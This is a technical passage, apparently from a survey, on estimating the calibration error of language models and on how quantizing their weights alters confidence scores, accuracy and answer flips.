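Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for the squared version of ECE, which averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones. They first remove the noise floor. Let u be an answer's outcome, 1 or 0, minus its confidence. A right answer with confidence 0.8 has u = 0.2, and a wrong one has u = −0.8. The usual calculation squares the average u in each bin, which includes multiplying each u by itself, and those products are positive even for a calibrated model.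 Sun and colleagues leave them out and multiply only the values of u from different answers in the same bin. For a calibrated model the remaining products average zero, so the estimate does too.

In simulations with 100 answers, the new intervals contained the true calibration error about as often as they should. A common alternative, the bootstrap, recalculates the error on many random resamples of the same answers. Its intervals missed the true value too often when the error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which would suggest miscalibration. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so the data were compatible with perfect calibration.

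They also tested four chat models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, using the models' stated confidence. Ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9% for Qwen-3-8B and 7% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. The noise-floor formula gives 14% for 100 answers in 20 evenly filled bins at 80% accuracy, so even a well-calibrated model could easily score as high as the other three did. Those three may still be miscalibrated, but 100 questions are too few to tell.

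These intervals assume that the test questions were not in the training data. When Sun and colleagues evaluated an overfitted image classifier on its own training images, its estimated calibration error was close to zero. A language model that has memorised a public benchmark could look well calibrated for the same reason.

### Estimators without bins

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE also multiplies the errors of different answers, but it doesn't use bins, so there is no need to choose how many. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's u by the next answer's, and averages the products. Neighbouring answers have almost the same confidence, so each pair works like a very narrow bin. The expected result never exceeds the true squared error.

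One test of RankECE used four language models that classify reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. The reference value came from 50,000 reviews. RankECE was closer to this value than binned squared ECE, whose accuracy depended heavily on the number of bins. Ten bins worked well for only two of the four models.

Such fine resolution makes rankECE noisier. For 1,000 answers with confidence near 0.8, rankECE must exceed about 0.008 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.09 between confidence and accuracy. Multiplying all the pairs within 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, as Sun and colleagues do, would cut the noise to about a sixth, but could miss errors that change sign within a bin. The basic version of rankECE also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, so clustered values like GPT-5.2's need an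 extended version.

V-ECE, proposed by Berta and colleagues, estimates the ordinary absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. It divides the answers into five parts and, for each part, trains a small recalibration model on the other four to predict accuracy from confidence. Each answer has a value u, which is its correctness (1 or 0) minus its confidence. V-ECE counts u if the predicted accuracy is above the answer's confidence and −u if it is below, then averages these values over all answers. They average to the true gap where the model gets the direction right and to minus the true gap where it gets it wrong, so mistakes can only lower the expected estimate. Chance does not raise the expected estimate either, because the answers being scored are not used to choose the direction.

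Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true error. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. Variants of V-ECE overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of tests, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that fit and score on the same answers. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with V-ECE in accuracy. Methods that reuse the same answers were also better at ranking models by calibration error, and ranking is closer to the task of comparing a model with its quantized copy.

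Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that any estimator of the squared error will be badly wrong for some relationship between confidence and accuracy, however large the test. If the model's confidences cover a range around 0.5, the worst-case error is at least 0.125. Every method therefore has to assume that accuracy does not change too abruptly as confidence changes.

### Comparing a model before and after quantization

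In a before-and-after comparison, the difference between the two ECEs matters more than either value. A paired design, in which both models answer the same questions with the same prompts and option order, removes much of the noise from that difference.

Testing the original model and its quantized copy on the same questions can greatly reduce the standard error of the difference in their accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.013. If two such models answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.018. If they answer the same set, the standard error depends only on flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With flips on 10% of questions, about equally in each direction, it is √(0.10 / 1,000) = 0.010. With flips on 2%, it is 0.004.

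The two models also need the same bin edges. Equal-width bins have them automatically. Software for equal-mass bins often sets the edges separately for each model, so setting them once for both is better, for instance from the two models' pooled confidences.

A paired bootstrap then gives an interval for the change:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
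2. Keep both models' answers to each drawn question together, and calculate the two ECEs with the fixed bins.
3. Subtract the original's ECE from the copy's.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling each model's answers separately would lose the benefit of the pairing. Even the paired interval is approximate. Sun and colleagues found the bootstrap unreliable for a single model with a small calibration error, and resampling adds further random variation to both ECEs. Much of this variation cancels when one ECE is subtracted from the other, but an interval that only just excludes zero is still weak evidence of a change.

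Subtracting the original's ECE from the copy's also removes only part of the noise floor, because quantization changes the confidences and moves answers between bins. The noise floor would cancel if the answers stayed in the same bins, with the same true gaps and accuracies. Suppose both models are perfectly calibrated and get 80% of 1,000 questions right. The original has 500 answers with confidence near 0.75 and 500 near 0.85. The copy has 250 each near 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. With bins 0.1 wide, the noise floor is 0.014 for the original and 0.019 for the copy, so ECE would appear to rise by 0.005. On 200 questions it would appear to rise by 0.010. If quantization bunched the confidences together instead, calibration would appear to improve.

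The bias can also make a real loss of calibration look smaller than it is. With 100 answers per bin and accuracy near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated original model has an expected ECE of 0.032. A quantized copy with a true gap of 0.04 in every bin has an expected ECE of 0.047. The expected rise in measured ECE is therefore 0.015, less than half the true rise of 0.04.

A team can estimate each model's noise floor by simulation. The team keeps the model's confidences and marks each answer right or wrong at random, with the probability of "right" equal to the confidence. The average ECE over many simulations is the floor for those confidences and bins. If the two models' floors differ by about as much as their measured ECEs, the change in ECE may be entirely due to the binning.

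The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is useful alongside ECE because it has no noise floor. It uses neither bins nor absolute values, so chance errors in opposite directions cancel. Its paired change also has an ordinary standard error. However, the signed gap cannot replace ECE, because real overconfidence on some answers can cancel real underconfidence on others.

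## Where a language model's confidence number comes from

Calculating ECE requires a confidence for each answer, but a language model does not directly produce one. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" 0.6, "The" 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.02. The 0.6 is the probability that the model's next token is "Canberra", which is different from the probability that Canberra is the correct answer. The 0.6 also leaves out replies such as "The capital is Canberra", which give the same answer but start with a different token.

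Researchers therefore derive a confidence number from these probabilities or from the text the model writes. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 widely used methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 compare repeated answers and 4 ask the model about its own confidence. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, equate confidence with token probability. But *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that token probabilities may be poor estimates of correctness after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

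### Scoring the listed options

On a multiple-choice test, cloze scoring appends each option to the question separately and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

S = Σⱼ ln p(tⱼ | question, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Every extra token lowers this sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so many studies divide S by the number of tokens, T. A softmax then turns the scores into a confidence for the option with the highest score:

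confidence = exp(S_chosen) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The averaged version uses S/T instead of S. The product of the option's token probabilities is exp(S), and their geometric mean is exp(S/T).

Suppose the question is what plants take from the air to make sugar, the options are "carbon dioxide" and "tiny drops of water", and each word is one token.

| | "carbon dioxide" | "tiny drops of water" | Confidence in "carbon dioxide" |
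|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | |
| Summed: exp(S) | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.96 |
| Averaged: exp(S/T) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The model and its answer are the same in both rows. If every question on a test had these scores and the model got 80% right, it would look overconfident with summed scores, with an ECE of 0.16, and underconfident with averaged ones, with an ECE of 0.21.

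Quantization can also improve ECE under one rule and worsen it under the other. Suppose rounding halves the probability of "carbon" to 0.1 and changes nothing else, so accuracy stays at 80%. With summed scores, confidence falls to 0.92 and ECE improves from 0.16 to 0.12, while with averaged scores, confidence falls to 0.50 and ECE worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

A third cloze rule, PMI (pointwise mutual information), subtracts the option's log-probability when it follows only the word "Answer:". This removes the advantage of options that are common phrases.

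In lettered scoring, the researcher instead lists the options as A, B, C and D and uses the probability of each letter as the next token. Shum and colleagues take the highest of these probabilities as the confidence. If the letters get 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the confidence is 0.45. The remaining 0.25 of the probability belongs to tokens that are not answers, so rescaling the four letters to add up to 1 raises the confidence to 0.60.

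### Asking the model

A researcher can also show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, compute

confidence = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

A related method, P(True), uses the probability of the word "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version for when token probabilities are unavailable, which involves asking the model several times and counting how often it replies "True".

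Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence, is a number the model writes. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt contains the question and the model's full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three forms of the request: a single number, two candidate answers with a probability each, and a set of probabilities that add up to 1. A model asked for a single number may assess only its top answer, while one asked for a set of probabilities has to divide its confidence among the candidates.

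Dai and Wang found that stated confidence was more clustered in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than in GPT-5.2. Gemini gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, models still wrote numbers near the top, so a given number did not reliably mean the same thing on different scales.

The written number also hides information. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that it keeps the digit the model wrote but discards the probability of that digit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formula that uses the probabilities of all ten digits, where each digit d stands for a tenth of the scale:

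confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Suppose the original model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.1, and rounding changes these to 0.6 and 0.4 in the quantized copy. If both models write their most probable digit, both write 9, but the formula gives 0.91 for the original and 0.79 for the copy.

### How far the constructions disagree

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the effect of the prompt by holding everything else fixed. Five open models answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations, and wrote a probability with each answer. Kim and Kang then computed each answer's token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, after different prompts, including the question alone and the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability.

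| Confidence | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but the one taken after the bare question is usually too low and the one taken after the original prompt is too high. After the bare question, the mean score was 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The prompt also changed the AUROC, which measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

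Changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token score by 0.287 on average, while changing the ECE estimator moved it by at most 0.027. Most of the prompt's effect came from the wording of the instruction, so a paper that reports only "token probability" omits wording that can determine its result.

In other comparisons, the gaps depend on the language or the model. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, but the two were about equal in English. The two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions, so the answers also depended partly on the method. On one fact-checking dataset, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini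 had an ECE of 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.38 with a token-based measure and 0.17 with a measure of consistency.

The way a confidence number is obtained can change how much more harmful one quantizer looks than another. Zhong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the yes-or-no probability, the Brier score rose by 21% under the 4-bit option of bitsandbytes, the library behind NF4, and by 24% under GPTQ. With stated confidence, it rose by 3% under bitsandbytes and 48% under GPTQ.

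### The scoring rule also changes measured accuracy

Abbas and colleagues show that the scoring rule can determine whether quantization appears to help or harm accuracy. They tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights, in their 16-bit form, under LLM.int8() and under NF4. One of their benchmarks was HaluEval, here 2,000 questions that each pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model from Hugging Face, they measured the change in accuracy under NF4 in four ways:

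| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged over tokens | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, original option order | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both option orders | −7.3 |

ECE is calculated from confidence and accuracy. If this model were overconfident and its average confidence stayed the same, the gap between them would shrink by 9.8 points under the first rule and grow by 13.6 points under the third.

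The disagreement is partly because several of these small models choose letters by position. HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, and the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the order reversed. Its cloze score was 47.6%, close to guessing. Order cannot affect the cloze score because the model is given one option at a time.

NF4 changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option. The rate rose in five and fell in three, by up to 11 points. When answers are scored by letter, a change in a model's preference for a position can therefore look like a gain or loss of knowledge.

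Abbas and colleagues tested whether the protocols measure the same effect by comparing 64 changes in accuracy, across eight models, two quantizers and four sets of questions. The changes under cloze scoring and lettered scoring correlated at only 0.10. When the researchers split each question set into random halves, the changes on the two halves correlated at 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. Two measures of the same effect with that much noise could still correlate at about √(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77, so noise alone would not explain a correlation of 0.10.

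Even when every option was shown in every position, the correlation with cloze scoring was only 0.13, so position preference explains only part of the disagreement. Cloze results also depend on the scoring rule. Of ten changes that were significant with averaged scores, only one was also significant in the same direction under both the summed and PMI rules.

These results come from two quantizers and from small models, which often struggle with the lettered format. Larger models may show less disagreement. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, four of the eight models already scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring, so neither protocol is always harder.

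### LLM.int8() answers depend on the batch

Programs usually process several prompts at once, in a batch, and pad the shorter ones to a common length. Neither batching nor padding should affect the answers. To check, Abbas and colleagues scored 500 HaluEval questions with six models in four batch arrangements. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the choices under LLM.int8() and at most 0.6% in the 16-bit models.

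Those percentages are large compared with the effect of quantization. Depending on the model, the number of 8-bit answers that changed with the arrangement was 57% to 119% of the number that flipped between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Repeating the same arrangement changed nothing, so rerunning the test that way would not reveal the problem. Padding alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of 8-bit choices in the three models tested.

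The likely cause is that activations are rounded. Different batch shapes produce tiny numerical differences even in a 16-bit model, and rounding to 8 bits can enlarge them enough to change an answer. When the researchers kept the activations in 16 bits, the effect fell to the level of the original models. NF4 rounds only the weights, and rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of its choices.

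Generated text varied even more. When SmolLM2-1.7B answered 520 harmful requests in two batch orders, 92% of its 16-bit responses were identical, compared with 4% of its 8-bit responses. A keyword detector's refusal label changed for one of the 16-bit responses and 35 of the 8-bit responses. The overall refusal rate was much more stable because the labels changed in both directions. Comparing individual answers under LLM.int8() therefore requires using identical batches and padding for both models, or running one prompt at a time.

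### Confidence in free-form answers

Most users don't give a chatbot a list of options. In free text, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, but each wording has its own probability. A common confidence score is the probability of the whole reply raised to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the reply, so that long replies don't automatically score low (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives this form). This score still measures only one wording, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that calibrated token probabilities don't directly give a confidence in the reply's meaning.

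It is also less obvious what a model's confidence should be compared with, because chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities and may answer the same question differently each time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets. Response calibration compares confidence with whether one particular reply is right. Capability calibration compares it with μ, the probability that a randomly sampled reply to the question is right.

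For the Brier score, the two are related by

capability error = expected response error − average of μ(1 − μ)

If a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and its confidence is 0.7, its expected response error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The last term is also 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the capability error is zero and the whole response error comes from the randomness of the model's replies.

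This matters for quantized models because a test often records only the reply built from the most probable token at each step. Rounding could reduce a model's success on a question from 90% to 60% of attempts without changing that reply. A capability test would detect this loss, but a response-level test would miss it. However, a capability test requires many replies per question. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 per question to estimate μ, which still leaves a standard error of up to 0.05.

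They also compared ways of predicting μ before the model answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stated confidence did worse than a yes-or-no probability for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.17) but better for gpt-oss-20b (0.12 and 0.24). For both models, the best results on this dataset came from comparing these unadjusted methods with a probe, a small linear model trained to predict μ from the language model's activations, which did better than either. A probe trained on the original model might give wrong values for a quantized copy, because rounding also changes the activations.

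### Agreement among sampled answers

Repeated sampling can supply the confidence as well as the target. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend this to free text. They sample 50 replies to each question, use another language model to group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. They call the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE.

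Using the same replies to choose the answer and measure its share makes the confidence too high on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. Across samples of ten replies, the more common answer has an average share of 0.62, because chance usually puts one answer ahead. The held-out version avoids this by choosing the answer from half of the replies and measuring its share in the other half.

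This bias could distort a comparison with a quantized copy. If rounding made the copy more evenly split between two answers, the same-sample confidence would be inflated more for the copy than for the original, which could hide part of the change. The held-out version has a smaller bias in the other direction. It sometimes chooses an answer that is not the model's most probable one, so its average confidence is slightly below the true top share.

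Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on three sets of hard questions. The held-out version had a lower ECE than both stated confidence and the same-sample version in 12 of 15 cases. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.52 with stated confidence and 0.18 with the held-out version.

A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 48% of the SimpleQA questions, but its average same-sample agreement was 0.84. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.20, lower than the 0.35 for held-out agreement. The model that groups the replies can also make mistakes, for example by treating two different dates as the same answer.

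### Choosing a construction for a quantized model

For a multiple-choice test, cloze scores are a reasonable default. They need no sampling and can show a small shift in probability even when the answer stays the same. Abbas and colleagues recommend reporting more than one cloze rule and saving every option's raw score so that others can recalculate the result. Letter probabilities make sense if the model will answer lettered questions once deployed, but the test should rotate the options through every position.

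Yes-or-no probabilities and stated confidence require a model to judge an answer as well as produce one, and quantization may damage its ability to judge separately from its ability to answer. Zhong and colleagues control for this by having every model rate the same pool of answers, collected from all of the models. This measures how quantization affects the rating, but not how well the quantized model's confidence matches the accuracy of its own answers. A team whose product shows users a stated percentage also needs to test the quantized model on its own answers.

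For free-form answers, held-out agreement is the most direct option, provided both models use the same number of samples, randomness setting and method of grouping replies. However confidence is calculated, Kim and Kang advise measuring it with the prompt the product will use, because a threshold set under one prompt may not work under another.

A difference in ECE is meaningful only if both figures use confidence scores calculated the same way. Abbas and colleagues limit comparisons further. Because their averaged cloze score is not a true probability, they compare its ECE only between versions of the same model. If a model's developer reports an ECE of 0.05 from letter probabilities and a team finds 0.12 for the 4-bit copy from cloze scores, the difference could come entirely from the method. To find out, the team would have to test the original model again with cloze scores.

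## How rounding the weights changes a model's confidence

A quantizer changes only the stored weights, but every layer multiplies its inputs by those weights, so every layer's output is slightly wrong. Each layer's error carries into the next layer, which adds its own. The last layer scores each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the change in confidence depends on how the errors add up across the layers.

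Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, to a 4-bit format called NVFP4. They ran the original and the rounded model on the same texts and compared their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. By the last layer, the difference was about a quarter of the size of the hidden state.

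In an untrained network of the same design, the final error was 5.5 times as large, although rounding changed the weights by about the same proportion. In the trained model, the error each layer adds tends to point against the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. When Chen and colleagues removed this opposition in layers 17 to 48, the final error, relative to the hidden state, almost tripled.

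The last layer reduces the error further, especially for the tokens with the highest scores. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 points, mostly because of a single benchmark. Even so, the most probable next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text.

Quantization causes larger errors on some texts than on others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods. The errors of two methods on the same texts correlated at 0.82 on average, so a text that causes large errors with one method usually does so with another.

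### What GPTQ minimises

GPTQ rounds the weights so that the squared error in each layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖², stays small on its quantization data. Frantar and colleagues compute the inputs X with the already rounded layers, so later layers can compensate for some of the earlier errors. The objective does not include answer options or their probabilities.

GPTQ's objective is the same for two rounding errors with equal squared error, even if they affect the model's confidence differently. Suppose a layer directly produced the scores of two options, 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.60. If rounding raises both scores by 0.3, the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but A's probability stays at 0.60 because the softmax depends only on the difference between scores. If rounding lowers A's score by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.3, the squared error is again 0.18, but A's probability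 falls to 0.45, which makes B the more likely option.

In *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization*, Toftrup, Federici and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 4 bits and found that the error in a layer's output correlated only weakly with the change in the model's output probabilities. Weighting each error by its effect on those probabilities gave a much closer match. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* reports that, given the same data, minimising layer errors nearly always produced a worse model than fine-tuning the quantized model on its overall loss.

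GPTQ is also limited by its quantization data. If X comes from random web pages, a pattern of activations that matters for medical questions but rarely occurs on those pages adds almost nothing to the squared error GPTQ minimizes. GPTQ can then round the weights in a way that produces large errors on that pattern.

### When an answer survives rounding

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, prove a result about when rounding changes an answer. The "calibration data" in their title are quantization data. The margin γ is the score of the original model's first choice minus the score of its runner-up. If every option's score moves by less than γ/2, the answer stays the same. If the runner-up's score rises by more than γ relative to the first choice's, the runner-up overtakes the first choice.

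If a model scores option A at 2.0, B at 1.4 and C at 0.5, A leads B by 0.6 and stays ahead as long as rounding moves each score by less than 0.3. For example, if A falls by 0.29 and B rises by 0.29, A still leads by 1.71 to 1.69. If A falls by 0.2 and B rises by 0.5, B gains 0.7 on A and leads by 1.9 to 1.8. Larger movements don't always change which option leads, because if all three scores rise by 5, the gaps between them stay the same. C can also take the lead, but only if it gains more than 1.5 on A.

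If rounding the weights moves no score by more than 0.25, the model's answer can change only on questions where its top two scores differ by 0.5 or less. If those questions make up 8% of a test, at most 8% of the answers will change.

Rounding the weights can change a model's confidence a great deal even when its answer stays the same. If there are two options and their scores differ by 0.6, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring option is 0.65. Changing each score by less than 0.3 cannot flip the answer, but it can move the confidence anywhere between 0.50 and 0.77.

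Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a quantized copy that gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The top answer is the same, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. If both models are right on 51% of such questions, the original's ECE on them is zero and the copy's is 0.95 − 0.51 = 0.44. A product that sends answers with confidence below 0.6 to a human reviewer would send all of these before quantization and none afterwards. The example is extreme, since the margin between the two options' scores grows from 0.04 to 2.94. An equally large change in the other direction would have flipped the answer.

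A given change in scores shifts confidence most when the answers are nearly tied. Raising the margin between them by 0.4 takes confidence from 0.50 to 0.60, but from 0.95 only to 0.97. This is consistent with Proskurina and colleagues' finding that 4-bit GPTQ changed confidence most where the original model had been unsure. They measured this on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage.

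Across a whole test, rounding the weights can stretch or shrink all the scores, favour one label, or scatter the scores at random. Each pattern affects accuracy and ECE differently, and real quantized models usually show a mixture.

### Sharpening and flattening

Suppose a model chooses between two options with confidence 0.8 on every question and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If rounding multiplies every score by 1.5, the odds become 4^1.5 to 1, or 8 to 1, confidence rises to 0.89, and ECE rises to 0.09. If rounding halves every score, the odds become 2 to 1, confidence falls to 0.67, and ECE rises to 0.13.

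Accuracy stays at 80% in both cases because the order of the scores does not change. Flattening can also improve ECE. If the original model had been right on only 67% of the questions, halving its scores would have calibrated it.

There is some evidence of flattening in language models. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports a smaller average gap between the two most probable tokens in a 4-bit model than in its 16-bit original. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a formula that Wu and colleagues proposed after studying 16 language models:

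margin after ≈ c × margin before + b

with c usually below one. *Sirius-Tiamat* tests the formula on a small model built to choose between options, and finds c between 0.95 and 1.01, so almost no flattening. Instead, b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, meaning that the original's first choice lost a roughly constant amount whichever option it was. At 3 bits the formula explained only 39% of the variation in margins, and the rest was scatter.

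### A shift towards one label

Rounding changes response bias when it adds a constant to one label's score on every question. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". The original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on 50 of them and 0.2 on the other 50, and is perfectly calibrated. Rounding then lowers the score of "yes" by 1.79 on every question, which divides the odds of "yes" by 6.

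| Questions | True answer is "yes" | P("yes") before | Right before | P("yes") after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.04 | 40 |

The copy answers "no" to everything, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. In the upper row, its confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.20, a gap of 0.40. In the lower row, its confidence is 0.96 and its accuracy is 0.80, a gap of 0.16. ECE therefore rises from zero to 0.28.

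The copy still ranks the questions as the original did, with a higher probability of "yes" for the upper row than for the lower one. That probability separates true "yes" questions from true "no" questions with an AUROC of 0.80 in both models. Adding 1.79 back to every "yes" score would restore the original answers and ECE.

Abbas and colleagues traced the largest rise in ECE in their study to a shift of this kind. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the ECE of SmolLM2-135M rose by 0.154 under NF4. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, while the true share was 62%. They corrected the shift by adding a constant to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores, estimating the constant on half of the questions and applying it to the other half. After the correction, the change in ECE was −0.031.

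The model had little ability to discriminate that quantization could degrade, since the AUROC of its "yes" probability was close to chance both before (0.52) and after (0.55). But Llama-3.2-1B, which had an AUROC of 0.77 on the same questions, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its ECE under NF4 rose by 0.037 before the correction but fell by 0.008 after it. A team that saw only the two uncorrected rises in ECE could easily conclude that the models had become worse at judging their own answers.

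### Scattered noise

Rounding can also raise some margins and lower others, with no consistent direction. Most answers stay the same, but near ties can change. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) measured this in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in text at many positions rather than strictly from left to right. Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits changed 47% of LLaDA's token choices with a margin below 0.1, and 51% of Dream's.

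Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, describe the noise with one formula. If the changes in the margin follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a choice with margin m flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The probability is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at a margin of σ and 2% at 2σ.

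They tested the formula on reward models, which score chatbot replies so a training program can tell which of two is better. It overestimated the flip rate for all 30 combinations of model and quantizer in their main tests, but at least 89% of flips had margins below 2σ, as it predicts. The formula was less accurate for chat models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B under plain rounding to 4 bits, it predicted that 24% of choices would flip, but 38% did.

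Accuracy can hide these flips. Under NF4, one reward model with a billion weights changed 119 of its 2,985 choices (4.0%), but accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports a similar balance in language models and calls it surprising, because a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Its explanation is that right answers tend to have larger margins and so flip less often. But in Shewale and colleagues' smallest model, the flips did not balance, and NF4 turned 133 right choices wrong and only 71 wrong ones right.

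ECE can hide flips too. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions. On 800 its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 720 right. The other 200 are near ties, with confidence 0.51 and 102 right answers. Its ECE is zero. Rounding now reverses half of the near ties, whether right or wrong, so that 0.51 and 0.49 change places:

- 51 right answers become wrong and 49 wrong answers become right, so 100 of the 200 are now right.
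- Accuracy on the whole test falls from 82.2% to 82.0%.
- ECE rises from zero to 0.2 × (0.51 − 0.50) = 0.002.

The quantized copy answers one question in ten differently from the original, but their ECEs differ by 0.002, which no ordinary test could distinguish from chance. ECE can miss the changed answers because it is calculated from each model's own confidence and accuracy, without comparing the two models' answers.

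Stronger noise raises ECE because it makes near ties look like clear decisions. If rounding moved each of those 200 margins up or down by 1, average confidence on them would be 0.73 while accuracy remained about 0.50. The near ties alone would then raise the ECE of the whole test to about 0.05.

The distance between the two models' probabilities is a much better guide to how many answers changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this distance as total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically about equal to the average total variation (median ratio 1.05). Calculating total variation doesn't require known correct answers, but it does require running both models on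 the same text.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling divides every score by one constant, T, so it can exactly undo sharpening or flattening. In the example where rounding multiplied the scores by 1.5, setting T = 1.5 lowers confidence from 0.89 back to 0.80 and returns ECE to zero.

Temperature scaling cannot undo a flip, because the highest score stays highest. In the three-option example, rounding put B ahead of A by 1.9 to 1.8, and B stays ahead at every temperature. Raising the temperature only lowers the confidence in B, from 0.46 towards one third.

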